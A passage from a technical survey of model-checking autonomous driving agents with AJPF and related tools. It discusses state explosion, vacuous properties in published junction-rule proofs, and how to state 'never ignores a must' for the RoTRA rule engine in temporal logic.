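The original agent fails this property. The counterexample is the path through states 1, 2, 4 and 6. In state 4 the light is not red, so the agent sets off. The light then immediately turns red, and in state 6 the agent believes it is red while *go* is still its last action. The fault is in the formula, not in the agent, because the formula compares an earlier action with a later belief. The mismatch would be worse under the 2008 definition of A, because *go* would count as performed for ever and every later red light would violate the property.

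The result also depends on when the interpreter checks the property. If it checked between acting and perceiving, the same formula would be true of the same agent, because the agent would not yet have the new belief. The interpreter's designer decides when to check. AJPF generally checks at the end of a complete reasoning cycle, and also when JPF detects that a run has ended or begun to repeat (Dennis et al., 2011).

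*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, a later paper by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, explains that the automaton runs on the ordinary virtual machine, which is much faster than JPF's. After each step, objects inside JPF record whether the agent has the relevant beliefs, goals and so on. The automaton reads these records only when JPF reports a transition, typically at a choice between agents or a random choice. If a belief appears and disappears between two transitions, the automaton misses it. That can't happen with the toy agent, because every perception is a random choice.

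### The road as a Java program

JPF can run only a complete Java program on one machine, so a Java class has to stand in for the sensors, the controls and the other road users. The AIL doesn't define how this environment model should behave, so whoever writes the model decides which percepts the agent may receive and what the agent's actions do.

To decide which percepts to offer, Dennis and colleagues go through the agent's program and find those that could affect it. The code for the environment model can be very short. This method for the toy agent follows the pattern of one in *Safe-ROS*:

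```
public Set<Predicate> generate_percepts() {
    Set<Predicate> percepts = new HashSet<Predicate>();
    if (random_bool_generator.nextBoolean()) {
        percepts.add(new Predicate("red"));
    }
    return percepts;
}
```

On an ordinary virtual machine, `nextBoolean()` returns true or false at random. During model checking, JPF explores both outcomes. The method doesn't model the camera, the junction or the timing of the lights, so the result doesn't depend on them.

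The environment model deliberately allows sequences of percepts that no road would produce, such as a traffic light that changes after every cycle. If a property fails, someone therefore has to check whether the counterexample could really happen.

Leaving a percept out of the environment model is more dangerous. The agent in *Safe-ROS* should stop a robot that is within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. The property is that whenever the agent believes the robot is *too_close*, it eventually believes the robot has *stopped*. The published extract of the environment model includes only the percept *stopped*. If the full version never included *too_close* either, the property would be vacuously true, because its condition would never be met.

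At each perception, *n* independent yes-or-no percepts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The toy agent's single percept gives 2, the cruise-control agent's four give 16, and ten would give 1,024. Over *k* perceptions there are 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences, so four percepts over five perceptions give more than a million.

JPF avoids most of this growth by recognising states it has already visited. Over ten cycles the toy agent could see 1,024 different sequences of lights, but it still has only six states. This helps less when an agent remembers more. If the agent keeps a belief about each of ten junctions it has passed, those beliefs alone can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

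Whoever writes the environment model can also rule out combinations of percepts. Independent percepts *red* and *green* give four combinations, and excluding "both" leaves three. This makes the check faster, but the proof then assumes that the camera software never reports both at once. Letting the environment change less often also reduces the number of states. In one satellite example from the two-stage paper, new messages could arrive only when the agent took an action.

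### Why it is slow

The developers of AJPF are open about its speed. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which two robots find and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. All three systems in the comparison checked the same property:

| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN, using a translation of the agents | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, with an older method for one agent language | 236,946 | 18 hours |
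| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF had by far the fewest states, but it processed less than one per second, while SPIN processed about 5,000. A single step in AJPF can be a whole reasoning cycle, which takes a great many Java instructions, and JPF executes each of them slowly. Dennis and colleagues caution that JPF itself had changed between the two experiments, so the second and third rows don't give a fair measure of the AIL's effect. They also cite a 2010 comparison that found similar delays in every agent model checker built on an existing tool. As recently as 2024, *Model Checking of vGOAL* described AJPF as particularly slow.

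Several measures keep the number of states down. The most important may be the atomic section, a stretch of code that JPF treats as a single step, without branching or backtracking. Without one around the start-up code, JPF would start the agents in every possible order and repeat much of that work as it backtracked. Dennis and colleagues report a significant speed-up from making the start-up code atomic but give no figure. They also use atomic sections within the reasoning cycle. Checking properties once per cycle, instead of after every rule, reduces the number of states further.

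None of this prevents state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues added agents one at a time to an auction and to a task-sharing system, the number of states grew exponentially. The number also depends on the property being checked, and ranged from 79 to 294 on one version of the task-sharing system. Some simple "eventually" properties require few states because AJPF can stop exploring a path as soon as the event occurs.

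### Handing the work to SPIN and PRISM

Building the states takes most of the time, so AJPF could build them once and pass them to a faster model checker. Dennis and colleagues implemented this in their two-stage paper. AJPF runs the program as usual, but instead of checking a property, it writes out a list of the states and the steps between them. A second tool then checks the property against that list.

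The test used SPIN to check an agent that directs four satellites into formation. The basic property was that the agent never believes something bad has happened. Harder versions of this property added premises, such as "whenever the leader has told satellite 1 its position, the leader eventually believes that satellite 1 is holding that position".

| Premises | AJPF alone | AJPF's export, then SPIN |
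|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s, then 4 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s, then 7 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s, then 16 s |
| 5 | Failed | 22 min 3 s, then 24 s |

Exporting to SPIN saves almost no time for a single property, because AJPF still does the slow part. The export took longer as the properties grew only because AJPF had more beliefs to track. Reusing one export for several properties does save time. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the five properties it could handle. Based on the same figures, one export with all the necessary beliefs, followed by SPIN on all six properties, would take about 23 minutes.

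The failure in the last row is a separate problem, a stack overflow that occurred while AJPF was building the Büchi automaton, before it could check anything. Dennis and colleagues also concede that there is much less assurance that AJPF's LTL checking is correct than that SPIN's is, since many people have used and improved SPIN over decades. For a safety case, this difference in assurance may be a better reason to export than speed is.

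Exporting, however, requires AJPF to build every state, including those it could have skipped for a particular property. A regulator may also want evidence that both tools are reliable, which can be expensive to produce. Dennis and colleagues don't think the export weakens the link with the real program, because AJPF already checked properties on an internal list of states that it had extracted from the program.

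PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, required a larger change. JPF explores every outcome of a random choice but doesn't record how likely each one is. Drawing a random decimal number would create up to 2⁶⁴ choices, far too many for JPF to explore. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a Java class that holds a short list of options with their probabilities. JPF creates a branch for each option, and AJPF labels the branch with that option's probability.

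One test combined AJPF with PRISM on a small aircraft agent whose radar detects 90% of potential collisions. AJPF alone could prove that if the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually takes evasive action. PRISM calculated that if a collision is possible in the environment, the agent has a 90% chance of evading it, as expected for a perfect decision-maker with that radar. AJPF took 3 seconds to export the states, and PRISM took 1.8 seconds to build and check its model.

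For the largest aircraft example, exporting the 408 states took 19 seconds, and PRISM needed another 1.3 seconds. AJPF alone took 13 seconds to check a similar property without probabilities. *Model Checking of vGOAL* concludes from these experiments that PRISM is significantly more efficient than AJPF, but Dennis and colleagues say that the two can't be compared in this way because they are used to answer different questions. Both methods require AJPF to run the program first.

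### Releases and recent use

The latest packaged release appears to be version 7. *The MCAPL Framework* (2024) dates it to July 2024 and lists it as under active development. The MCAPL Project's code collection includes AJPF, the AIL, Gwendolen, a version of GOAL and a simple motorway simulation.

*Safe-ROS* (November 2025) is a recent use of AJPF, on an agent with one plan. The robot was required to stop "immediately", but AJPF could not express this, so the property has no deadline. The team proved that the agent eventually believes it has stopped, and used simulation and laboratory tests to check the robot's behaviour. JPF is also still used outside agent research. *Petrify* (2026) compares a new deadlock checker with JPF and one other established tool, and describes JPF as mature, with more than 20 years of history.

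## The junction rules that have been checked with AJPF

The agent that AJPF checked against junction rules was developed from a simulated taxi that had no traffic rules. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, the taxi carries passengers across a grid and avoids fixed obstacles. If obstacles on three sides make a crash unavoidable, the taxi should hit the one that will damage it least. AJPF confirmed that it chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage one if there is one. Damage here means damage to the taxi only, so the proof would still hold if the low-damage obstacle were a person. The check covered one ride and three obstacles and explored 25,465 states.

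Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote emergency plans for the taxi, such as braking when a crash is unavoidable and the human isn't ready to take over. Alves, Dennis and Fisher added traffic law in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, with five plans for Rule 170. They also described in words a property for AJPF to check later: the agent does not enter a junction while a road user is crossing it or while there is no safe gap.

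### Three rules and nine squares

In 2021 Alves and colleagues ran that check on a larger agent, which handles Rules 170, 171 and 172, the first three of the Highway Code's 14 rules on junctions. They chose junctions because many crashes happen there. In US figures they take from a Waymo safety report, 24% of the vehicles were turning or crossing at an intersection just before the crash.

Rule 170 advises drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who are crossing, and enter only when there is a large enough gap. The Highway Code now also includes pedestrians who are waiting to cross, but the wording in the 2021 study does not. Under Rule 171, drivers MUST stop behind the line at a stop sign. Under Rule 172, drivers emerging across broken white lines MUST give way to traffic on the main road. Alves and colleagues translated all three rules into LTL before writing the agent.

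The junction is a grid of nine squares. The car starts at (0,0), drives to (0,1) to look around, and enters by moving to (1,1). The sign stands at (0,2). Other road users occupy either squares that the car could move into or squares that it can't reach. A Java environment model randomly sets whether the sign is a stop or give-way sign, whether a road user is in the way, and whether there is a safe gap.

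The published part of the agent has 14 plans. Four of them, without their coordinates and with the long goal names shortened, are:

```
+stop_sign : {B sign} <- +stopped, +!enter_171;
+give_way_sign : {B sign} <- +given_way, +stopped, +!enter_172;
+!enter_171 : {B at_roadjunction, B stopped, B to_watch} <- watch;
+safe_gap : {B no_road_user} <- enter;
```

At a stop sign, the agent adds the belief *stopped* and takes on the goal of entering under Rules 170 and 171. It then looks for road users. If it sees one, it waits and looks again until the junction is clear. Next it keeps checking for a gap until it finds one. It enters only if it still believes that there are no road users. At a give-way sign it follows the same steps under a different goal, so someone reading the log can tell which rule it applied.

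Alves and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and list its limits. Its single agent has no speed or trajectory and doesn't avoid collisions, because its only job is to follow the programmed rules. They kept the grid small partly because model checking scales badly with grid size. They also left out the geometry of the road. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) addresses that omission by extending a logic of lanes and positions to cover junctions. It notes that the few existing formal versions of traffic rules capture only their timing.

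### Eighteen properties in UPPAAL and twelve in AJPF

Alves and colleagues first designed the system in UPPAAL, the model checker with clocks, as five timed automata, one each for the car, the junction, the sign, the road user and the gap. The clock starts when the car reaches the junction. Looking for road users may last until time 3, for example, and the car may not enter the junction before time 2. The Highway Code doesn't give these numbers, so the researchers invented them, reasoning that a driver must look in two directions at a T-junction and three at a crossroads.

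All 18 UPPAAL properties passed, each within a hundredth of a second. One is that the car never enters the junction while a road user is crossing, and the team checked versions of it with one, two and three road users. Unlike the AJPF properties, it concerns the road user itself rather than the agent's belief about one. This difference matters less than it would on a road, because the model's junction automaton always sends the car correct information. Another property is that the car eventually enters after the junction signals that it may. Sixteen of the 18 properties relate to Rule 170.

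The UPPAAL model then served as a design for the Gwendolen agent. Unlike in the platoon study, no theorem connects the two sets of results, and Alves and colleagues describe the two stages as independent.

AJPF checked 12 properties of the agent program itself, four of which are in the table. Alves and colleagues write D for the agent's last action. All the beliefs about road users and gaps refer to the square (1,0).

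| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ap4 | □(D *wait* → (B *road_user* ∧ B *busy_roadjunction*)) | If the agent waits, it believes there is a road user and the junction is busy |
| ap6 | □(D *check_safe_gap* → ¬B *busy_roadjunction*) | If it checks for a gap, it does not believe the junction is busy |
| ap10 | □(D *enter* → ¬B *road_user*) | If it enters, it does not believe there is a road user |
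| ap12 | □(D *enter* → ((B *safe_gap* ∨ B *new_safe_gap*) ∧ B *no_road_user*)) | It enters only if it believes there is a gap and no road user |

The last two are easy to confuse. An agent that never looked would satisfy ap10 but break ap12, which requires the agent to believe that nobody is there.

Property ap6 shows the kind of programming mistake these checks can catch. When the agent sees a road user, it adds the belief *busy_roadjunction*. Once the road user has gone, a later plan adds *free_roadjunction*, deletes *busy_roadjunction* and only then checks for a gap. If the programmer forgot the deletion, the agent would believe the junction was both busy and free, and AJPF would report a violation of ap6.

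Every property passed, and each run found 703 new states in 6 to 10 seconds on a laptop processor. The runs are similar because AJPF builds the states of the same program each time. AJPF also counted eight end states, which probably correspond to the combinations of two kinds of sign, a junction that starts busy or clear, and a gap that is initially present or absent.

The researchers set up three layouts, but the published results cover only the one in which a single road user stands where the car could go and two others stand out of its way. They ran the agent in the remaining layouts as ordinary tests, four times each. One of those layouts is harder because it has road users on three squares that the car could enter, so properties about (1,0) alone wouldn't be enough for it.

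### Two properties that are true from the start

The other properties include two, ap1 and ap2, that mention the belief *stopped*. They are the closest that the AJPF results come to Rule 171, so their exact form matters. As printed, ap1 is:

(B *sign* ∧ B *stopped*) → □G *enter_171*

The "if" part of the formula concerns only the first state of a run. An LTL formula describes a run from its first state, only the operator □ extends a condition to later states, and here □ covers only the goal. The formula therefore does not mean what Alves and colleagues say it does, which is that when the agent believes there is a sign and that it has stopped, it always obtains the goal of entering under Rules 170 and 171.

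In the first state the car is at (0,0), away from the junction. The agent already believes there is a sign at (0,2), because its programmers gave it the layout of the grid. It doesn't yet believe that it has stopped, since it adds that belief only after reading the sign. The "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whatever happens next.

Logicians call this vacuous truth. In the same way, a driver who has never met a stop sign can truthfully say that they stopped at every one. The formula ap1 is so weak that it would still be true of the agent if its goal were replaced with *drive_into_hedge*. The same goes for ap2, which adds the belief *given_way* to the "if" part and has the goal for Rule 172.

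Alves and colleagues do not discuss this, and the formulas they ran may differ from the ones they printed. Three of the other properties, ap3, ap5 and ap12, each lack a closing bracket in print, and a tool would normally reject them. Oddly, AJPF also explored the same 703 states for ap1 as for the rest, although the first state already settles ap1 and it could have stopped there. The code is in a public repository, so someone could check the original files to see which formulas were run.

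Misplaced brackets also appear in the emergency study, where Alves and colleagues print the braking property with the bracket after "always" closing before the arrow. Read literally, the property covers only runs in which a crash is unavoidable at every moment and the human is never ready. The spelling also differs between the plans, which test for *unavoidable_obstacles*, and the property, which refers to *unavoidable_obstacle*. If the program that ran had received only the plural form as a percept, the property's condition would never have been true.

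The obvious repair to ap1 is to put "always" around the whole formula:

□((B *sign* ∧ B *stopped*) → G *enter_171*)

The published agent would fail this version. It adds *stopped* at a give-way sign as well as at a stop sign, but at a give-way sign it then adopts the goal for Rule 172 and never the one for Rule 171. Even at a stop sign, it adds *stopped* before it adds the goal. The goal is also a perform goal and soon ends, whereas no published plan removes *stopped*. Keeping the second "always" in front of the goal would make this version even harder to satisfy, because the agent would have to hold a perform goal for ever.

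A better repair uses the belief that tells the two signs apart:

◇B *stop_sign* → ◇G *enter_171*

If the agent believes at some point in a run that there is a stop sign, then at some point in that run it has the goal of entering under Rules 170 and 171. The corresponding version of ap2 uses *give_way_sign* and *enter_172*. These formulas are also evaluated from the first state, but "eventually" allows a later state to satisfy their conditions, and the random sign makes each condition true on some runs. They suit this agent because it meets only one junction per run. According to the published plans, both should hold, provided that AJPF checks the agent's goals while the goal is present.

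### Whether the car stops

Even a repaired ap1 wouldn't prove that the car obeys Rule 171, because the formula specifies which goal the agent adopts after seeing the sign, whereas the rule governs what the car does before it crosses the line. None of the 12 AJPF properties requires that the car enter only after stopping. The belief *stopped* appears only in the "if" parts of ap1 and ap2.

The property □(D *enter* → B *stopped*) would be simple to add, and the published agent would almost certainly pass, but the belief *stopped* doesn't establish that the car has stopped. The first step of the stop-sign plan, `+stopped`, writes the belief into the agent's own memory. No action to stop the car comes before it, and no sensor reports that the car is stationary, so the belief in effect records that the agent has read a sign. In their table matching the UPPAAL model to the agent, Alves and colleagues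 classify *stopped* as a belief that the agent adds, not as a percept or an action.

This design is defensible in a world without speed, where the car comes to a halt by moving to (0,1) and staying there until it performs *enter*. The UPPAAL results offer similar support, because the car can't enter until at least two units of time have passed on its clock. But neither point would apply to a vehicle with a real speed controller. If the controller let the car roll slowly up to the line and across it, the agent would believe *stopped* throughout.

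The belief *given_way* has a similar history. In the earlier agent for Rule 170, Alves and colleagues made giving way an action that the agent performed after seeing a road user. In the 2021 version, the agent adds it as a belief when it sees the sign, before looking at the traffic. The earlier paper also lists *stop* as a possible action, but the published 2021 plans never use it.

Using such an action, two plans could replace the one for stop signs:

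```
+stop_sign : {B sign} <- stop;
+stationary_at_line : {B stop_sign} <- +!enter_171;
```

Here *stationary_at_line* is a percept that the vehicle supplies when its speed is zero and it is behind the line. The plan for *enter_171* would then test for this belief instead of *stopped*. With the "release" operator, Rule 171 becomes:

◇B *stop_sign* → (B *stationary_at_line* R ¬D *enter*)

Under this property, if the agent ever believes there is a stop sign, it must not enter the junction until after the first moment it believes it is stationary at the line. If that moment never comes, it must never enter. The published agent would fail this property because its environment provides no information about whether the car is moving. A short counterexample would be a run in which the agent reads the stop sign, sees no road user, finds a gap and enters.

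### What the twelve checks do support

Eight of the 12 results avoid the problem that affects ap1 and ap2. Each has an action (waiting, checking for a gap or entering) in its "if" part. Alves and colleagues publish the log of a run in which the agent looks repeatedly until the junction is clear, looks repeatedly for a gap and then enters. Those conditions therefore do come true, and the eight results describe something about the agent's behaviour.

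Together they establish that, in this environment, the agent never enters the junction while it believes that the junction is busy or that a road user is on the square it watches. It also enters only when it believes there is a gap. The printed formula for ap12 is missing a bracket. If the bracket belongs where the written explanation implies, the agent also enters only when it believes there is no road user. Under the usual convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", the printed formula would let the agent enter with the belief *safe_gap* and no belief about road users.

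This result is mainly about Rule 170, which is advice. It also covers much of Rule 172, because an agent that waits for a clear junction and a gap is giving way, regardless of what it has stored under *given_way*. It does not cover the must-directive in Rule 171.

The environment is also easier to handle than a real junction. By the published description, a road user appears or disappears only when the agent performs an action to look for one. After the agent has seen a clear junction, it may have to check several times for a gap, and nobody can step into the road during those checks. An environment model in which road users could appear or disappear at every perception would test the agent much harder. The final plan would probably still work if the reports stayed consistent, since it tests for *no_road_user* immediately before entering. But ap10 might then fail in the same way as the toy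 agent's "never goes on red" property, if a pedestrian appeared just after the car entered.

### Checking the properties as well as the agent

A vacuity check tests whether the "if" part of a property can ever be true. For a property of the form □(*p* → *q*), the simplest way is to try to prove □¬*p* with AJPF, and the attempt should fail. For ap10, this means trying to prove □¬D *enter*, that the agent never enters. The counterexample would be a run in which the agent does enter, which shows that ap10 applies to at least one run. If AJPF instead proved □¬D *enter*, ap10 would provide no evidence of careful driving.

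The check for ap1 has to match its printed form, so it omits "always" and tests only whether ¬(B *sign* ∧ B *stopped*) holds in the first state. It does, which exposes the problem. Adding "always" would hide the problem, because the agent believes *stopped* later on.

Property ap3 also needs a check. It states that if the agent believes it is at the junction at (1,0), it eventually believes either that there is a road user or that there isn't. But the car waits at (0,1) and watches (1,0). Either the coordinates have been swapped somewhere or the condition never comes true, and trying to prove □¬B *at_roadjunction(1,0)* would show which. At the speeds Alves and colleagues report, a dozen such checks would take about two minutes.

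Planting a fault, as Webster and colleagues did with their aircraft, can reveal a missing property, which vacuity checks can't do. Suppose a programmer deletes *stopped* from every plan in the junction agent, both where the agent adds it and where a guard tests for it. The program would then contain nothing about stopping, but the car would perform exactly the same actions as before. The agent would still satisfy all 12 properties as printed. The properties ap1 and ap2 would stay true because an agent that never believes *stopped* can't satisfy their "if" parts, and the other ten never mention the belief.

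## Stating and proving that an agent never ignores a "must"

The junction agent's traffic rules are written into its plans, so changing a rule means changing the agent. Collenette and colleagues instead put the rules in a separate program, RoTRA, which any driving agent can query for a list of what it must and should do. A proof about the agent then only has to cover how it treats that list. They state the "must" property in one sentence, without a formula.

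### How RoTRA produces its list

The car sends RoTRA a description of its situation, made up of a context, a set of beliefs and a set of intentions. The context is either "standard" or "emergency". A belief might be that the light is red, and an intention might be to approach the traffic light. Each of RoTRA's rules has the same three parts, plus a set of actions labelled "must" or "should". A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* if all of these hold, where ⊆ means "is a subset of":

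- beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*)
- intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*)
- context(*r*) = context(*s*)

The car has to report everything the rule mentions, and may report much more. RoTRA collects the labelled actions of every rule that applies and returns them as one list.

RoTRA is a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Two of its rules cover Rule 226 of the Highway Code, on lights in poor visibility:

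| Name | Context | Belief | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| r226a | Standard | *visibilitySeriouslyReduced* | Must switch the headlights on; should switch the fog lights on |
| r226b | Standard | *visibilityClear* | Must switch the fog lights off |

Neither of these rules mentions an intention. Collenette and colleagues translated the 307 rules of the Code by hand into 313 Prolog rules, leaving some out and splitting others. They left out Rule 37, on powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters, and Rule 94, which tells drivers not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility. They kept duplicates, such as Rule 236, which repeats the duty to switch fog lights off, to make the program easier to compare with the Code.

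Their example is a car that has driven out of fog with its fog lights still on. It reports a standard context and four beliefs: the fog lights are on, visibility is clear, the car is driving and the headlights are on. RoTRA returns four directives:

- *must-consideration_others*
- *must-drive_care_attention*
- *must-fog_lights_off*
- *must-not_drive_dangerously*

RoTRA has no control over the vehicle, so whether the fog lights go off depends on the agent.

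The subset test has two effects that matter for a proof. An extra belief can add directives but never remove one, so a car that reports fewer beliefs can only shorten its list of directives. A directive also stays on the list for as long as its conditions hold. As printed, r226b returns "fog lights off" at every query on a clear day, even if the fog lights are already off.

RoTRA should be fast enough. For a car approaching a red light, with 15 reported beliefs, including that all the passengers are wearing seat belts, it returned an answer in about a thousandth of a second on a 2020 desktop computer.

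### Turning "never ignores" into a formula

PSL, AJPF's property language, has no operator for "ignore", so a formula has to connect the agent's belief that a directive is in force with its actions. Below, *must(stop)* is the belief that "stop" is on the current list, and the agent obeys by performing the action *stop*. As before, B stands for belief and A for the agent's last action. The formulas leave out the agent's name because there is only one agent.

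Each directive needs its own formula. PSL allows an underscore to match any value (Dennis, 2024, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*), so B *must(_)* means that at least one "must" is in force. But the matched value can't be reused elsewhere in the formula, so PSL can't express "whatever the agent must do, it does".

The obvious first attempt is that the agent eventually does what it must:

□(B *must(stop)* → ◇A *stop*)

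This formula is too weak because it sets no deadline. An agent that drives through a red light and stops for petrol an hour later satisfies it. The formula is also too strict for fog lights. On a clear day, "fog lights off" never leaves the list, so the agent would have to keep sending the command for ever. An agent that switched the lights off once and then only steered and braked would violate it.

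It's tempting to add an exception for directives that lapse:

□(B *must(stop)* → ◇(A *stop* ∨ ¬B *must(stop)*))

That makes things worse, because a car that has driven through the red light is no longer approaching it. "Stop" is then no longer on the list, so the formula is satisfied even though the car ran the light.

A better idea is that the agent does nothing else first. To express this, it helps to treat each query to RoTRA as an action, *query*, and to let the list change only when the agent performs it. This fits RoTRA, which returns one list per query. The formula is then:

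□((A *query* ∧ B *must(stop)*) → (A *query* U A *stop*))

If the agent has just queried RoTRA and must stop, its last action remains *query* until it becomes *stop*. This sets a deadline in actions rather than seconds. This formulation also works for directives that stay on the list, provided that the agent repeats the command after each query. Repeating commands for lights and brakes does no harm.

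Unfortunately, the formula is too strong when several musts apply. If the list contains both *must(stop)* and *must(headlights_on)*, whichever the agent does first breaks the formula for the other, so no agent could pass. The formula has to let other compulsory actions go first:

□((A *query* ∧ B *must(stop)*) → (A *query* U (A *other* U A *stop*)))

Here A *other* means that the last action was one of the other actions a must can require, such as switching on the headlights. After the query, the agent may perform any number of these actions, or none, and then it has to stop. Driving on or querying RoTRA again before stopping violates the formula. By this definition, an agent ignores a must if it does anything optional, or fetches a new list, before it has done what the current list requires.

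An agent can still satisfy the formula without obeying the law in two ways. If a list ever contained both "headlights on" and "headlights off", a conflict RoTRA doesn't check for, an agent would pass by switching them on and then off. An agent that never queries RoTRA would also pass, because the "if" part would never be true. The check must therefore also include □◇A *query*, which requires the agent always to query again eventually.

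AJPF's property files use a slightly different notation. According to Dennis, they write D for the last action and allow "not" (~) only directly in front of an operator such as B or D. The "if" part therefore has to become a set of alternatives:

```
[] ( ~D(car, query) || ~B(car, must(stop)) ||
     (D(car, query) U
       ((D(car, headlights_on) || D(car, fog_lights_off))
         U D(car, stop))) )
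```

### Prohibitions

No action fulfils a prohibition, so "until the agent has done it" makes no sense. RoTRA labels prohibitions "must" as well and puts the "not" into the name of the action, as in *must-not_drive_dangerously*. For a ban on overtaking, the natural formula is:

□(A *overtake* → ¬B *must(not_overtake)*)

If directives arrive at every perception, this can cause the same kind of false alarm as the toy agent's "never goes on red" property. When an agent overtakes lawfully and then reaches a stretch of road where overtaking is banned, *overtake* is still its last action, so AJPF would report a violation.

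One repair begins the check only when overtaking is banned and is not already the last action:

□((B *must(not_overtake)* ∧ ¬A *overtake*) → (¬B *must(not_overtake)* R ¬A *overtake*))

From then on, *overtake* can't become the last action until after the agent believes the ban has ended. This removes the false alarm, but an agent that overtakes lawfully, learns of the ban and immediately overtakes again would wrongly pass, because A shows the same action both times.

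Treating the query as an action fixes this problem. The list can change only at a query, which makes *query* the last action. So whenever A *overtake* is true, the agent still has the list it had when it overtook, and the natural formula is correct without changes. However, Dennis and colleagues define A to cover only actions that change the environment, so the environment model has to count every query as a change, even if the new list is the same as the old one.

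None of these formulas specifies what a car should do if the ban begins while it is alongside a lorry, because actions in PSL have no duration.

### A small agent that forgets its headlights

The following Gwendolen agent is an illustration, and nobody has run it in AJPF. It handles four directives: stop, switch the headlights on, switch the fog lights off, and don't overtake.

```
:name: car
:Initial Goals:
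drive [perform]
:Plans:
+!drive [perform] : {True} <-
    query, +!headlights [perform], +!fog_lights [perform],
    +!move [perform], +!drive [perform];

+!headlights [perform] : {B must(headlights_on), ~B must(stop)}
    <- headlights_on;
+!headlights [perform] : {True} <- +no_change;

+!fog_lights [perform] : {B must(fog_lights_off)} <- fog_lights_off;
+!fog_lights [perform] : {True} <- +no_change;

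+!move [perform] : {B must(stop)} <- stop;
+!move [perform] : {B must(not_overtake)} <- follow;
+!move [perform] : {True} <- overtake;
```

The agent queries RoTRA, deals with its headlights and fog lights, decides how to move, and starts again. Gwendolen normally picks the first plan that applies, so the plans with the guard `True` are fallbacks. The belief `no_change` only gives the fallback something to do. The agent overtakes whenever the list allows it.

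The environment model may return any subset of the four directives after each query, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible lists. AJPF's standard environment class would need a small change because, as Dennis explains, it normally draws new percepts after every action, whereas this example needs new ones only after *query*. The example also assumes that the interpreter updates the agent's beliefs as soon as it perceives the list.

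Because the proof allows any list, it doesn't depend on the Highway Code. Someone could correct a rule in RoTRA, or replace the British rules with French ones, and the proof would still hold as long as the lists contained only these four directives. This generality is useful because Collenette and colleagues designed RoTRA so that a car could switch between countries' rules.

There is a mistake in the agent's first headlights plan. The programmer added `~B must(stop)` to the guard so that nothing would delay the braking. The property for headlights is:

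□((A *query* ∧ B *must(headlights_on)*) → (A *query* U ((A *fog_lights_off* ∨ A *stop*) U A *headlights_on*)))

AJPF should find a counterexample like this one:

1. The agent performs *query*, and the list contains *must(stop)* and *must(headlights_on)*.
2. The guard of the headlights plan is false, so the fallback runs and the headlights stay off.
3. The agent has nothing to do about its fog lights, and performs *stop*.
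4. The agent performs *query* again without having switched on the headlights, which breaks the property.

On a road, this would be a car waiting at a red light in fog with its headlights off. Neither a test at a red light on a clear day nor a test in fog on an open road would catch the fault. The weaker "eventually" formula would also fail, but only on runs where the light stays red forever or the fog lifts before the light changes, and a programmer might well dismiss those runs.

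Deleting `~B must(stop)` repairs the agent. After each query, the repaired agent switches its headlights on if the list requires it, switches its fog lights off if the list requires it, and performs exactly one of *stop*, *follow* and *overtake*. Its choices depend only on the current list, so a reader can check all 16 cases by hand, and each satisfies the formulas. The agent may send two lighting commands before it brakes. AJPF has no clock, so it can't check whether that delay matters.

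By default, AJPF creates a new state at every reasoning cycle. Users can turn this setting off to get fewer states, but it has to stay on for this agent. The agent's only random choices come at queries, so without the setting AJPF could skip the actions in between, which would invalidate the check.

This agent goes wrong because its programmer added a priority that looked sensible. A real driving agent would have many more such priorities, as well as its own goals, so it needs a proof much more than an agent that only obeys a list of rules.

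It would also have many more directives. Twenty directives give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. The agent above still has its old list when it queries for a new one, so JPF has to try every old list with every new one. That makes 256 combinations for four directives and about 1.1 trillion for 20. Adding a step that discards the old list before each query would reduce these numbers to 16 and about a million. In one example in Dennis's manual, AJPF explored 2,055 states in 14 seconds. At that speed a million states would take about two hours, and a million lists would take longer because each list produces several states. Excluding lists that RoTRA can never return would help, but the proof would then depend on the rules again.

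Collenette and colleagues call the proof straightforward, which seems fair for directives that are single commands, once somebody has found the right formula. Nobody appears to have published the proof since they proposed it, although a thesis or project report could contain one. Sartor and colleagues encoded junction rules 170 to 183 in Prolog and in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic, but they look for violations in a simulation. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend AJPF for checking a robot's executive decisions. Their sample property is that the agent eventually believes it has reached its destination.

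### Musts that are not single actions

Only one of the four directives in the fog-light example, "fog lights off", is an action a car can simply carry out. The others are to be considerate, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. No command completes any of these, so the formulas above don't apply to them. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that consideration is very difficult to define and measure, and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

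The name of a goal has no effect on how the car drives. If the agent had a permanent goal called *drive_care_attention*, AJPF could confirm in seconds that it always has this goal, but that wouldn't show that it drives with care and attention. For the same reason, the junction agent's belief *stopped* doesn't show that the car has stopped.

A more honest option is to prove the property only for musts that are single actions, and to state this restriction. The simulation by Collenette and colleagues gives some idea of what such a proof would be worth. Their cars drive on a grid and see only the nearby squares. At each step all the cars choose their actions at once and then carry them out together. The test agents all try to finish as quickly as possible, and differ in how they use RoTRA's advice:

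| Agent | What it obeys | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Every must and should | Waited for the traffic to pass, then turned |
| Morally bankrupt | Musts only | Turned in front of oncoming traffic, leaving it no room |

They also tried a "proactive" agent, which asked for advice about its next predicted situation as well as its current one. It drove just like the reactive agent. They say this is because many rules already refer to what the driver intends to do, so a car that reports its intentions is already looking ahead. They describe what they saw in each scenario but don't report how many runs they did or how often anything crashed.

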